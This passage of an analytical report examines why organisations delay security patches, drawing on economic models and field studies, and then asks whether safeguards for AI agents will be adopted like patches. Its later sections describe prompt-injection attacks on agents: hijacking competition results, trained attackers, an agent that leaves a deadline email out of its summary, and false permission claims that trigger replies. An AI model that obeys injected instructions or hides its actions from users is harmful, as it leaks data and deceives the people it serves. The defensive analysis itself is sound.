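| | Military, clients | Military, network | Financial, clients | Financial, network |
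|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency installations in the year | 5 | 6 | 2.2 | 0.75 |
| Longest wait for a patch | 6 days | 0.5 days | 10 days | 3.5 days |

The military organisation therefore installs every network patch on arrival. The financial firm waits longer to install both network and client patches, because it considers an interruption as bad as a leak. Neither installs every client patch immediately.

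When the price of an emergency installation rises from three to six times the regular price, the financial firm's longest wait for a client patch rises from 10 days to more than 45. An organisation that can patch only by stopping a production line may therefore have good reason to wait weeks, even if it worries about security as much as other organisations do. Ioannidis and colleagues chose their settings after talking to practitioners rather than estimating them from records of real organisations, so the differences between the columns are more useful than the exact numbers of days.

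### Relying on other people's tests

Waiting reveals a patch's faults only because other organisations install it first. If the patch is bad, they suffer the damage, and the organisations that wait learn from it without being harmed. Economists call this free-riding. Beattie and colleagues admit in a footnote that their advice would become much less effective if everyone followed it, and add that they do not expect everyone to listen.

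Suppose, in the example, that three-quarters of the early installers wait instead, and faults come to light a quarter as fast. The time constant rises from 25 days to 100. At a daily risk of 0.01%, the best wait rises from 49 days to 58, and the expected loss more than doubles, from $742 to $1,580. Waiting is then only slightly better than patching at once, which has an expected loss of $1,786. If every organisation waits 49 days, no faults come to light during the wait, and each has an expected loss of $2,276.

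In practice organisations differ enough that some always go first. Those with exposed machines face too much risk to wait, and some have test systems on which a bad patch does little harm. The others can then wait to see whether the patch causes problems. Waiting helps in this way only if the patch spreads gradually. When an update reaches everyone at once, as CrowdStrike's did in July 2024, nobody can learn from the first failures.

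### The cost that falls on others

An organisation that patches early helps others by finding faults in the patch. Patching late can harm others, because attackers may use the unpatched machines to send spam, infect other computers or flood a website with traffic. Anderson and Moore compare this externality to air pollution and congestion. Both effects encourage organisations to wait longer than would be best for everyone.

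If a breach costs other people as much as it costs the organisation, the full cost of a breach in the example is 20 times that of a failed patch. At 0.01% a day, the best wait for everyone is then 32 days, compared with 49 for the organisation alone. An externality of that size can therefore explain about two and a half weeks of delay, but not six months.

In *Market Segmentation and Software Security*, August, Dao and Kim (2018) model an unpatched user's chance of being attacked as proportional to the share of users who are unpatched, and the loss from an attack as proportional to how much the user values the software. Users who value it highly pay to patch, and the rest, who are not necessarily careless, take the risk. *Designing User Incentives For Cybersecurity*, an opinion article in *Communications of the ACM*, contrasts a company whose online shop depends on the software with one that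 values it just enough to buy it. For the second company, careful testing and installation may cost more than the protection is worth.

In a simplified version of the model, the software is free, users' valuations are spread evenly between $0 and $1,000, and patching costs $80. If nobody patched, each user would expect to lose half of the software's value to attacks. If 40% of users are unpatched, each of them expects to lose 40% of that, or a fifth of the value. For a user who values the software at $400, this loss is $80, the same as the cost of patching. Users who value it at more than $400 therefore patch, and the other 40% do not.

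The unpatched share cannot fall to zero in this model. If everyone else patched, the last user would face no risk and have no reason to spend $80. Each user who patches lowers the risk to the others, which gives them less reason to patch.

### Mandates, rebates and taxes

August and Tunca (2006) compare four policies for this situation in *Network Software Security and User Incentives*. Under self-patching, users decide whether to patch, without any incentive. A mandate requires every user to patch. A rebate pays part of the cost of patching. A usage tax makes the software more expensive for everyone, which drives away the users who value it least, who are also the least likely to patch.

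| Software | Conditions | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | Security risk and patching cost both high | Rebate |
| Proprietary | Security risk or patching cost low | Self-patching |
| Free | Security risk and patching cost both low | Rebate |
| Free | All other conditions | Usage tax |

For proprietary software, the ranking is the same whether the aim is to maximise the vendor's profit or society's welfare. Mandates rank first in none of the four cases. Tunca and August (2004), in a seminar version of the same work, say that mandates generally reduce both profits and welfare.

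The $80 example shows why. With self-patching, the average cost per potential user, counting both attacks and patching, is $64. A mandate eliminates the attacks, but nearly everyone has to pay $80, and those who value the software at less than that give it up, so the average cost rises to $77. A $27 rebate would bring the average down to its lowest possible level, just under $63, with a third of users unpatched.

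The rebate gains very little here. If patching itself cost $20, the unpatched share would halve to 20% and the average cost would drop to $18, not counting what the vendor spent to make patching cheaper. Government Technology's *Using Software Security Patches* reports similar advice from Tunca, that a vendor does best to spend its money on making patches more reliable and easier to install. This also lowers the chance that a patch fails, which removes part of the reason to wait.

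The case against mandates depends on who suffers the harm. In these models the victims are other users of the software, who can protect themselves by patching. Neither the patients in the WannaCry attack nor the clients of the accountancy firm whose agent sends out tax returns could do that. If each attack in the example costs outsiders as much as it costs the user, the average cost of self-patching rises to $80, which makes the mandate slightly better at $77. A rebate of $53 would reduce the average cost to $68, but someone has to be willing to pay it.

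August and colleagues propose another option, in which vendors charge more for a version that lets customers decide when to patch than for one that updates itself. Customers who want to wait would then pay something for the risk they create. In their model, this greatly reduces the number of unpatched users and raises the vendor's profit. But it can reduce total welfare if automatic updates cause customers little trouble, partly because the new prices lead some people to stop using the software.

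### Sharing costs or damage with the vendor

The vendor's release dates also affect how long a customer waits. Cavusoglu, Cavusoglu and Zhang (2008), in *Security Patch Management*, model one vendor that chooses when to release patches and one firm that then chooses when to install them. Their combined losses are lowest when their cycles match. If the vendor releases patches every 30 days and the firm installs them every 45, successive patches wait 15, 30 and 0 days, whereas none would wait if both followed the same schedule.

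The vendor and the firm may settle on different cycles because each considers only its own costs. Cavusoglu and colleagues test two remedies. Under cost sharing, the vendor pays part of the firm's patching costs, and under liability, it pays part of the damage from a breach. Cost sharing can align the cycles and achieve the best result for both. Liability alone cannot do so unless the cycles already match. This is probably because compensation for a breach does not make patching cheaper for the firm and reduces what it stands to lose by waiting.

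## Finding what causes delay inside an organisation

Models of patch timing treat an organisation as a single decision-maker that compares the cost of patching with the cost of waiting. But in a large organisation, one team may download a patch, another test it and a third restart the server, and a manager or customer may have to agree first. Two studies help separate deliberate waiting from delay that nobody chose. One follows a few teams closely for more than four years, and the other tracks the web servers of over 150,000 US organisations for 18 years.

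### Patching 1,500 health-service servers

*Why, How and Where of Delays in Software Security Patch Management* (Dissanayake, Zahedi and colleagues, 2022) studied an Australian state's health agency and the American company that patched its 1,500 servers. Staff from both organisations met every two weeks and tracked their tasks in spreadsheets. The researchers analysed the spreadsheet entries from October 2016 to May 2021 and observed 66 of the meetings.

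The agency's timetable allowed four weeks to install a patch after its release, and about another month to resolve any problems. The researchers excluded 43 of the 232 closed tasks, for instance because they were duplicates or had no end date. Of the remaining 189, 132 (about 70%) ran late.

They found 417 mentions of nine kinds of cause, about three for each late task. The counts of specific problems below come from *A Deep Dive into the Socio-Technical Aspects of Delays in Security Patching*, a seminar talk by one of the researchers (Babar, 2022).

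| Cause | Share of mentions | Most common problems (number of mentions) |
|---|---|---|
| Poor coordination | 24.9% | Slow approval (37); not knowing how far a task had got (22) |
| Late inputs | 16.8% | Late reports (16); late scheduling information (15) |
| Complex patches | 13.7% | Dependence on other software or hardware (30); faulty patches (12) |
| Work that needs a person | 13.4% | Troubleshooting (23); installation by hand (17) |
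| Limited capacity | 9.6% | Shortage of staff and other resources (24) |
| Organisational procedures | 7.4% | Slow approval from senior management (18) |
| Service downtime | 6.0% | Services that could not stop for a restart (13) |
| Limits of the tools | 4.6% | Inaccurate results (9) |
| Poor planning or execution | 3.6% | Too few checks after installation (6) |

Coordination and late inputs together make up 41.7% of the mentions. Most of these problems arose between the teams themselves, not with software vendors or hospitals. Waiting for approval accounts for 69 mentions, or one in six, including 14 cases in which a customer such as a hospital was slow to agree.

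The 6% figure for downtime is probably too low, because it leaves out those 14 cases, which were counted as coordination even though customers hesitated mainly over the interruption to their service. Including them raises the share to 9.4%. Restarts were still a minor cause of delay at this agency, which weakens one objection to comparing patches with agent settings.

Of the delays, 54% occurred while staff were installing the patch and 15% occurred during testing. Fear of faulty patches should mostly delay testing, so such fear does not seem to have been the main problem. But the delays in testing lasted longer, averaging 3.6 months.

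### A one-week task that took eleven months

One task in the spreadsheet was to replace old versions of Internet Explorer on the agency's Windows 2008 servers. The plan allowed a week for it.

1. On 29 June 2018 the contractor raised the task.
2. On 7 September, ten weeks later, a team still had to approve a price quote.
3. On 19 October the agency had yet to confirm the approval. The contractor also had to supply a list of the servers that needed the new version.
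4. On 23 May 2019 the task closed, almost 11 months after it began.

None of the recorded steps was technically difficult. The contractor could probably have prepared the list of servers while the quote was waiting for approval, but the entry doesn't mention the list until October. This was a paid upgrade, so it needed more paperwork than an ordinary patch.

### Limits of the health-service study

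The two organisations worked under one contract, so the study describes a single patching arrangement. Sharing the work creates approvals and handovers that a company patching its own servers would not need. A spreadsheet used to coordinate the two organisations is also likely to record many coordination problems. Dissanayake and colleagues do not claim that their results apply everywhere. They expect complex patches and restarts to cause delay in other industries too, but slow approval from senior management may not affect a small organisation with one team.

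The percentages show how often each cause came up, not how many days it added, so a missed email counts as much as an old system that took months to replace. The researchers looked for causes only in the late tasks, so the same problems may have been just as common in the 57 that were not late. They also left out 36 tasks that were still open, which probably included some of the slowest.

### Eighteen years of web servers

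When a browser opens a website, the server often reports the name and version of its software. The Internet Archive, a non-profit that saves copies of websites, keeps this information. Murciano-Goroff, Zhuo and Greenstein (2023) used it in *Upgraded software and embedded improvements* to study 150,854 US organisations that ran Apache, a free web server program, between 2000 and 2018. For each month with a saved copy, they checked whether the organisation's version had a severe flaw that a newer version fixed.

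They then examined what organisations did in the six months after each of 15 releases that fixed severe flaws. This gave them 161,106 cases, counting an organisation once for each release that affected it. In 12% of these the organisation updated within two months, and in another 12% it updated after two to six months. In the remaining 76% it had not updated after six months.

*Navigating Software Vulnerabilities* (2024), the latest version of the paper, reports that 57% of organisations were using software with severe flaws even though a secure version was available. Bitsight's scans also show slow patching. If organisations patched at a steady rate, Edwards's median of 621 days for flaws outside the KEV catalogue would mean about 82% were still open after six months.

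The web server figures probably overstate the danger. Some Linux suppliers, including Red Hat, add security fixes to an older Apache release without changing its main version number, so a repaired server can look vulnerable from outside. Some flaws affect only certain set-ups, and the researchers could not see whether an organisation had other defences, such as intrusion detection.

### Whether a warning speeds up installation

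To find out what makes an organisation update sooner, Murciano-Goroff and colleagues used a hazard model. The hazard is the chance that an organisation updates in a given month if it has not done so yet. In their preferred model:

hazard for organisation i after t months = baseline for i after t months × exp(b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + …)

Each X is a circumstance that can change over time, such as whether the current version has a publicly known severe flaw. Each b measures that circumstance's effect on the hazard. If b is 0.214, the hazard is exp(0.214) = 1.24 times as high.

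Giving each organisation its own baseline prevents a misleading result. Suppose one company updates every two months and another every two years, so the second has known flaws in its software most of the time. In pooled data, most months with a known flaw would come from the slower company, and flaws would appear to slow updating. The full data showed this pattern when the researchers used one baseline for everyone, with a known severe flaw associated with a 16% lower hazard of updating. When they compared each organisation only with itself, the hazard was 6.9% higher.

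Almost all of the response came within three months of disclosure, when the monthly chance of an update was 24% higher. Given this result, the 2023 abstract's claim that disclosing severe flaws "does not jolt firms into installing" the fixes is too strong. The 2024 abstract says only that it does not jolt all organisations. The effect is still small. The average chance of an update was 6.2% a month, so a 24% increase raises the share of organisations that update within three months from 17.5% to about 21%.

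The release of a new minor version had a much larger effect, nearly doubling the hazard. The number of severe flaws the new version fixed made no measurable difference. Each change to the software's features lowered the hazard by 0.7%, so an update with 20 such changes, about the average, had a hazard roughly 13% lower than one with none. Organisations seem to respond more to how easy an update is than to how much danger it removes.

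### Habits, stakes and cloud hosting

An organisation's location, revenue and number of IT staff barely predicted whether it would update promptly. Its past updating was a better predictor. Compared with organisations that had updated once in their first nine months of data, those that had updated more often had 21% lower odds of taking longer than two months to install a fix, and those that had not updated at all had 18% higher odds. If an organisation that had updated once has a 12% chance of installing a fix within two months, these odds imply a chance of about 15% for one that had updated more often and 10% for one that had not updated.

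A five-point gap is modest, but nine months of history is only a rough measure of a habit. The hazard model gives stronger evidence. Adding industry, state, size and many other traits to the model did not remove the misleading result that known flaws slow updating, but giving each organisation its own baseline did. However, the baseline includes everything about an organisation that stays the same, so it could reflect a careless routine, a permanent staff shortage or an old application that works only with an old version of Apache.

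Organisations with more to lose from a breach were not clearly better at patching. In a revised draft of the same paper, Murciano-Goroff, Zhuo and Greenstein (2024) found that websites with heavy traffic were 2.6 to 5.0 percentage points more likely to have a severe flaw for which a fix existed. According to *Software Vulnerability Management*, a summary by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, financial organisations were about 3 points more likely to have such a flaw and healthcare organisations about 2 points less likely. News of breaches in the same state or industry had little effect.

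In the hazard model, busy sites responded 17% more strongly than others to a new minor version. This is consistent with the finding that they had more flaws, because the model measures each site's response against its own usual pace, which may be slow.

Cloud hosting made a larger difference. In the revised draft, organisations whose websites ran on Amazon's, Microsoft's or Google's cloud were 10.9 to 19.9 percentage points less likely to have a severe flaw with an available fix. The evidence that hosting made them update faster is less clear. In the 2023 draft, among organisations that had not updated in the first two months, those on the cloud had at least 40% lower odds of still not having updated by month six. But the effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out flaws that were hard to exploit.

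The hazard model also gives a mixed result. Organisations on the cloud updated less often in general. They responded more strongly to new minor versions, but not enough to make up for the lower starting rate. One possible explanation is that organisations install a current version of Apache when they move to the cloud, which would leave them with fewer old flaws without making them any quicker to update afterwards. Customers who rent a basic cloud server also still have to update Apache themselves, unlike those whose vendor runs the whole service.

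### Split incentives between teams

In many organisations, an operations team is responsible for keeping systems running and a security team for preventing breaches. Someone in operations who approves a patch risks blame if a server fails afterwards, because everyone can see the failure and it is usually easy to find out who installed the patch. They get little credit if the patch prevents a breach, because nobody can show that an attack would otherwise have succeeded.

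Suppose a patch has a 5% chance of causing a $10,000 failure, and the flaw it fixes carries a 0.1% daily risk of a $100,000 breach. As in the earlier waiting model, about 70% of the patch's faults become known within 30 days. In this example, the operations manager bears the full cost of a failed patch but only a tenth of the cost of a breach.

| | Patch today | Wait 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss to the organisation | $500 | $3,150 |
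| Expected loss that the manager answers for | $500 | $450 |

The manager does slightly better by waiting, but waiting makes the organisation's expected loss six times as high. This is like an externality, except that the harm falls on another team instead of another organisation. A warning about the flaw would not change the manager's choice if the manager already knew the risk, but holding the manager accountable for overdue patches as well as outages could.

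The health-service study contains some evidence of this pressure. One meeting became heated after hospitals complained that their printers had stopped working, because the contractor had not checked the systems properly after patching. A participant said that staff always phoned the ambulance service before patching, even when they had its approval, to avoid shutting down a system in the middle of an operation. These cases show that outages are visible and that staff worry about them, sometimes with good reason, but not how much delay the worry causes.

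A survey cited by Nurse offers some further support. More than half of the professionals thought that badly executed patches carried a greater risk of instability than a data breach. But the question concerns patches that go wrong, and a breach can do great harm without making a system unstable. Nurse also suggests that cyber risk is harder to grasp for people outside security teams. At Equifax, the US credit agency that suffered a huge breach in 2017 after failing to install a patch, the chief information officer described patching as a responsibility "six levels down". That remark suggests distance from the problem more than fear of an outage.

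Split incentives are hard to tell apart from ordinary slowness. On one of the health agency's servers, patching clashed with a nightly backup, so in May 2019 the staff asked for permission to patch between 6 and 9 a.m. Five weeks later, the business side had not replied. The people they asked may have feared disruption, or they may not have dealt with the request.

### Testing the rival explanations

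Each of the main explanations for delay predicts a different pattern and calls for a different remedy.

| Explanation | Expected pattern | Remedy that should help |
|---|---|---|
| Rational waiting | Delays are limited, and shorter where a breach would cost more | More reliable patches that cost less to install |
| Inattention | News of a flaw has little effect, and habits persist | Warnings that reach someone responsible, or updates that need no decision |
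| Lack of capacity | Delays are longer where staff have more work than they can do | More staff or less manual work |
| Poor coordination | Delays are longer where more people have to agree or supply information | Fewer approvals and restart times agreed in advance |

Rational waiting explains little of the delay in either study. The health agency had already allowed time for testing, so its late tasks missed deadlines it had set itself. Faulty patches account for only 12 of the 417 mentions. Some of the US organisations that updated between two and six months after a release may have been waiting for others to test it. But 76% of the US organisations had still not updated after six months, when few faults would be left to discover.

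Some organisations might reasonably decide never to patch, like the users in August and colleagues' model who place a low value on the software. If this kind of reasoning explained delay, the busiest websites should have had the fewest flaws, but they had slightly more than other sites. This evidence is not decisive, because an outage caused by patching would also cost a busy site more. Evidence that large, complicated updates spread more slowly supports part of the economic argument. It suggests that organisations respond to the work patching requires, even if they do not weigh it carefully against the risk.

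Inattention is a better explanation for many of the US organisations. They responded briefly and weakly to disclosures, and hardly at all to breaches at similar organisations. More warnings would probably have a limited effect on them, since a severe disclosure led only about four more organisations in every hundred to update within three months. Inattention cannot explain much of the delay at the health agency, where staff discussed patches every two weeks. They still lost track of tasks, but another alert about the flaw would have given them no new information.

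Whether a lack of capacity looks like a major cause of delay depends on what counts as capacity. Shortages of staff, equipment and time make up 9.6% of the mentions in the health-service study. Including work that tools could not do without a person raises the share to 23%, almost as much as coordination. The contractor's staff spent 15 to 20 hours a month redoing schedules when patching moved outside its normal hours, so better coordination would also have freed some capacity. In the web server study, organisations with more IT staff or larger IT budgets did not clearly patch faster. Those figures cover only 2017 and do not show how much work each team had. Like the 2025 scanner data, they give little support to the idea of a simple limit on how much organisations can patch.

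Poor coordination is the best-supported explanation for the health agency's delays, although the joint contract makes it look more important than it would be in most organisations. The web server study does not measure coordination directly. Larger organisations were more likely to have unfixed flaws, as one would expect if more people have to agree, but they also tend to have more complicated systems. If coordination is the main problem, hiring another technician will not help much, because patches will still wait for a manager's signature. A standing agreement on when servers may restart would remove that wait for every later patch.

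Most late tasks at the health agency had more than one cause, so removing one of them would not always have saved time. For example, the Internet Explorer upgrade needed both an approved quote and a list of servers, so faster approval would have helped only if the list had been ready too. Dissanayake and colleagues list 17 strategies the teams used against delay, including frequent communication and backup servers that kept services running during restarts, but did not measure how much time any of these saved.

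## Testing whether an agent safeguard behaves like a patch

Many of the health agency's late patches were waiting for someone to approve a step or send some information. At the accountancy firm, a manager could stop the agent from sending email in a minute, without asking anyone. Safeguards like this should be quicker to adopt than patches. But the firm has to do without the agent's emails for as long as the safeguard is in place, and it still isn't fully protected.

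| | Patch | Agent safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Who can install it | Usually the organisation that runs the software, once the vendor has released a fix | The vendor for model updates; the deployer for permissions, isolation, approval and monitoring |
| Cost | Mostly one-off | Mostly recurring |
| Effect on the weakness | Removes it | Makes an incident less likely or less harmful |
| Checking success | A scanner can usually tell whether a machine has the fix | Tests cover only the attacks that someone has tried |
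| Shared list of problems | CVE records and the KEV catalogue | Broad categories of attack, but no list of unsafe set-ups |
| Harm to others | Attackers can use unpatched machines against other people | Clients and correspondents can suffer, and one attack can work on many agents |

### Who can act, and what it costs them

Unlike patches, most agent safeguards have no release date. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, leaves isolation, access limits and monitoring to deployers, and the choice of tasks to users. The accountancy firm could therefore have narrowed its agent's permissions on the first day of use, so a forecaster should measure the firm's delay from that day.

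A patch may take an afternoon to test and install, and then it needs no more work. If staff have to approve every outgoing message, the firm pays for their time as long as it uses the agent. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*, OpenAI advises users to keep agents logged out of accounts where possible, check confirmation requests carefully and give specific instructions. Each of these also takes some effort on every task.

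Security practitioners speak of a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to material from strangers, and the ability to send information out. An attacker needs all three to steal the firm's tax returns, so the firm can block the theft by removing any one of them. But the agent also uses all three in its ordinary work. The Frontier Model Forum's suggestions for an email agent would affect the firm like this:

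- If the agent reads email only from trusted senders, messages from new clients wait for a person.
- If it can open only part of the mailbox, it cannot answer questions that depend on the rest.
- If it can write only to approved addresses, someone has to keep the list up to date.

Isolating an agent is more like applying a patch, because most of the work is in the setup. But an isolated agent cannot do jobs that need the systems it can no longer reach.

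### A weakness without a complete fix

Prompt injection resembles an older attack called SQL injection, in which someone types a database command into a website form and the database carries it out. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that language models have no equivalent defence because a model predicts the next piece of text from all the text before it, and nothing inside it separates instructions from data. He thinks developers may only ever be able to reduce the risk.

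This view is now common. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a paper on AI agents in healthcare, calls prompt injection "a structural feature, not a fixable bug". OpenAI has said that such attacks on AI browsers may never be fully solved, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (2025).

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) makes a more general argument. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. The agent should process the refund if that is true, but the same email is an attack if it is false. A rule that ignores such statements will block genuine refunds, and a rule that accepts them will let attackers through. The paper concludes that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate requests.

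They present this as an informal argument, and it does not rule out having the agent look up the approval in the finance system or ask the head of department. That would distinguish the true claim from the false one, but it would take time on every request, so the burden would again be recurring. The argument also does not establish how often attacks will succeed, and most firms would be satisfied with a rule that stopped 999 attacks in 1,000 and delayed a few refunds.

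Some designs do give firm guarantees for narrower tasks. CaMeL, from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, turns the user's request into a small program and tracks where each piece of data came from. A stranger's email then cannot add a step to the program. But according to Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, an agent cut off from outside material this way would also ignore a genuine approval. Designs like CaMeL therefore suit tasks whose steps the user can specify in advance.

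### What the 2026 tests found

In a public competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models, and 8,648 succeeded. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes rose steadily with the number of attempts, so the participants were not running out of attacks that worked. They could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. Real attackers rarely know this much, and Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound.

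Newer models have done much better on some tests. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* describes a test of 129 browser scenarios in which no attack succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. That result depended on auto mode, which combines probes that scan incoming material with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. Without auto mode, 3.7% of attempts succeeded.

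The coding tests are less reassuring. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, published in July, reports a success rate of 0.56% for an automated attacker with 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reported a higher rate of 2.68% for the same attacker against Opus 5, probably because the new test passed some requests to an older model, as Anthropic's products do. The testers then trained a stronger attacker, which had a success rate of 90.93% against Opus 5 on the same scenarios.

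The September results for Fable 5.1 also vary widely between tests:

| Test | Attempts that succeeded without extra safeguards | With extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Browser | 2.64% | 0% (auto mode) |
| Control of a computer's screen | 0.07% | 0.07% (probes) |
| Coding, earlier attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% (probes) |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% (probes) |

Anthropic calls the stronger attacker a stress test because that attacker was trained on the scenarios used to score it, so the 12.80% is not an estimate of how often a real attack would work. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. Vendors are making progress, but a new attacker can raise the success rate of attacks from below 3% to above 90% without any change to the model, while a patched flaw does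 not come back when attackers improve.

### Checking whether a safeguard works

A technician can usually confirm a patch by checking the software's version number. A good test result for an agent safeguard, however, may only mean that the testers used weak attacks. Adding more attacks does not always help. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may contain the same attack many times.

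Some safeguards do harm that a narrow test would miss. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian compared Meta's Llama model with SecAlign, a version further trained to resist prompt injection. They asked each model only to summarise email, but included messages claiming that the assistant had permission to reply. The original model wrongly sent a reply in 54.0% of cases and SecAlign in 88.2%. Neither model sent anything in response to a set of more obvious attacks, so a test with only those attacks would have found no difference in safety, although SecAlign flagged fewer of them (54.6%, compared with 89.8% for the original).

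Safeguards can also interfere with one another. To prevent misuse, Fable 5.1 passes requests that look like hacking to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger coding attacker, about 64% of requests went to the older model, and every successful attack came through it, with none from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A deployer could hardly have discovered this alone.

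Human approval is easy to switch on but hard to evaluate. The Frontier Model Forum warns that users may click through requests without reading them, creating an illusion of oversight. The firm in the example could have a record of staff approving every message and still have sent the tax returns.

A deployer also cannot assume that it will notice a failure. In the competition, an attack usually succeeded only if it triggered the harmful action and left no trace in the agent's final reply. In one scenario, the agent marked an email about an important contract deadline as read and left it out of the summary, which otherwise looked normal.

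### Shared lists and harm to others

Agent security has no close equivalent of the KEV catalogue. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, ranks prompt injection first among the risks of applications built on language models, but this is a category of risk, and the accountancy firm cannot tell from it whether its own set-up is dangerous. CVE numbers can be assigned to bugs in particular agent products, but not to the firm's choice to give an agent the whole client archive, because that choice is not a flaw in the product.

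Lists of working attacks exist, but deployers mostly cannot see them. Dziemian and colleagues gave each AI company the attacks on its own models and gave the full set to the UK and US government institutes. They published only 95 attacks, all against one open model. Wider publication would also help attackers, and deployers would have no patch to install in response. The Frontier Model Forum also notes that many agent security problems still lack standard tests. The argument from patches to agents depends on a known risk and an available remedy, and a deployer without a list of working attacks can be less sure of both.

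An agent safeguard is most like a patch in that going without it can harm others. Like an infected computer, a hijacked agent can spread an attack, for instance by sending malicious messages from an address that the recipients trust. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that falls for it. An average success rate can hide this danger, because a rate of 0.1% may mean either that every attack works once in a thousand tries or that one attack in a thousand works every time. In the second case, whoever finds that attack can use it on every firm with the same agent.

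The deployer bears some of the harm too. The accountancy firm could lose clients after a leak, and in some industries the deployer is clearly accountable for the failure. *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Mick McNeil, as saying that "No vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection." A bank that accepts this has more reason to pay for its own safeguards than a firm that expects the vendor to take the blame.

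### Why a recurring cost leads to adoption now or never

The earlier calculation for patches gave a best number of days to wait, because the chance of a faulty patch fell over time. A safeguard with a recurring cost gives a different answer. Suppose it costs r dollars a day and prevents every incident. If the firm adopts it on day t and uses the agent for T days in total, its expected cost is:

daily risk × loss × t + r × (T − t)

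Each extra day of waiting saves r but adds that day's expected loss. The firm should adopt the safeguard at once if the daily expected loss is larger than r and never adopt it if r is larger, so adopting after a delay is never the best choice.

Take a safeguard that costs $200 a day and an incident that would cost the firm $500,000. The two sides balance when the daily risk is 200 / 500,000 = 0.04%, or about 14% over a year. The expected costs over a year on either side of that threshold are:

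| | Daily risk of 0.02% | Daily risk of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt on day 0 | $73,000 | $73,000 |
| Adopt on day 90 | $64,000 | $100,000 |
| Never adopt | $36,500 | $182,500 |

If the safeguard stops only half of incidents, the firm gets half the benefit for the same price, so the threshold doubles to 0.08% a day, or about 25% a year. Few managers are likely to believe that their agent has a one-in-four chance of causing a half-million-dollar loss this year, so many would turn the safeguard down.

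A patch is different because its cost is one-off. At a daily risk of 0.01%, the same firm loses an expected $50 a day by leaving a flaw open, so a patch that costs $2,000 to install pays for itself in 40 days. At that risk, a safeguard that costs $200 a day loses the firm $150 a day for as long as it is kept. Organisations therefore have reason to postpone patches, but they may entirely refuse safeguards with a recurring cost.

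This also changes the effect of harm to others. If an incident costs outsiders another $500,000, the risk threshold that counts everyone's losses is 0.02% a day, or about 7% a year. A firm whose annual risk is between 7% and 14% will refuse a safeguard that is worth its cost to society. In the patch example, an externality of the same size lengthened the wait by only 17 days.

"Never" holds only while the risk and the cost of the safeguard stay the same. If a daily risk of 0.01% doubles every six months, it reaches the threshold after a year, and a sensible firm would adopt the safeguard then. From outside, this would look like a year's delay. A fall in the safeguard's cost could also lead to later adoption. But if neither changes much, the survival curve for a safeguard should drop early and then go flat. A forecaster would need to estimate what share of deployers will ever adopt it before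 estimating how long they will take.

### Multi-factor login as a test

Multi-factor login requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, as well as a password. It makes account theft much less likely but still possible, and it adds a few seconds to each login. It is therefore a fair test of what happens to a safeguard that takes up users' time repeatedly, and Twitter, Google, GitHub and Microsoft have all published figures on its use.

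| How the service offered it | Service | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Optional | Twitter, late 2021 | 2.6% of active accounts used it |
| Optional | Google, early 2018 | Under 10% of active accounts used it |
| Optional | GitHub, a site for sharing code, May 2022 | About 16.5% of active users had it |
| On by default | Google, 2021 | Google enrolled over 150 million people, and thefts of their accounts fell by half |
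| On by default | Microsoft, new business customers from late 2019 | Most customers left it on |
| Required | GitHub, 2023 | 95% of the contributors who received the requirement complied |

The figures for optional safeguards fit the adopt-now-or-never result. Twitter had offered two-factor authentication since 2013, yet the share of accounts using it rose only from 2.3% in late 2020 to 2.6% a year later. That looks like a flat curve with few adopters, whereas organisations closed more than half of the flaws on Qualys's 2025 curve within four weeks.

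The reason for the low uptake is less clear. Suppose a company has 100 employees who each spend 20 seconds a day on the extra step, and an hour of their time costs $40. The step then costs the company about $22 a day. If a stolen account would cost it $500,000, the safeguard is worthwhile when the risk of theft is above 0.0044% a day, or about 1.6% a year. Many companies probably face a higher risk than that, so a careful calculation would not explain why they didn't use the safeguard.

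Microsoft's experience suggests that many organisations had never considered whether a second proof of identity was worth the friction. Customers who had considered it and decided against it would have switched the feature off, but most kept it. Microsoft's default also requires the second proof only at some logins, which makes it easier to tolerate. Low adoption of an optional safeguard can therefore come from inattention as well as refusal, and a default can overcome the inattention without making the safeguard less inconvenient.

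Most of these figures describe individual people, who may have little to lose from a stolen Twitter account. GitHub could restrict the accounts of anyone who ignored its requirement, a power that a government agency or an insurer may not have over an agent's deployer. A login prompt appears a few times a day at most, whereas an agent may ask for approval dozens of times an hour, so deployers would have more reason to switch off the approval requests.

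### The case against the comparison

Most security patches leave software as useful as it was before, but an agent safeguard often removes part of what the deployer bought. If the accountancy firm's agent saves $800 of work a day and a rule against sending email halves that, the safeguard costs $400 a day. If the potential loss is $500,000, the firm should refuse the safeguard unless the risk of that loss is above about 25% a year. Such restrictions will cost more as agents become more useful, so the patching record may make deployers look more willing to adopt them than they will be.

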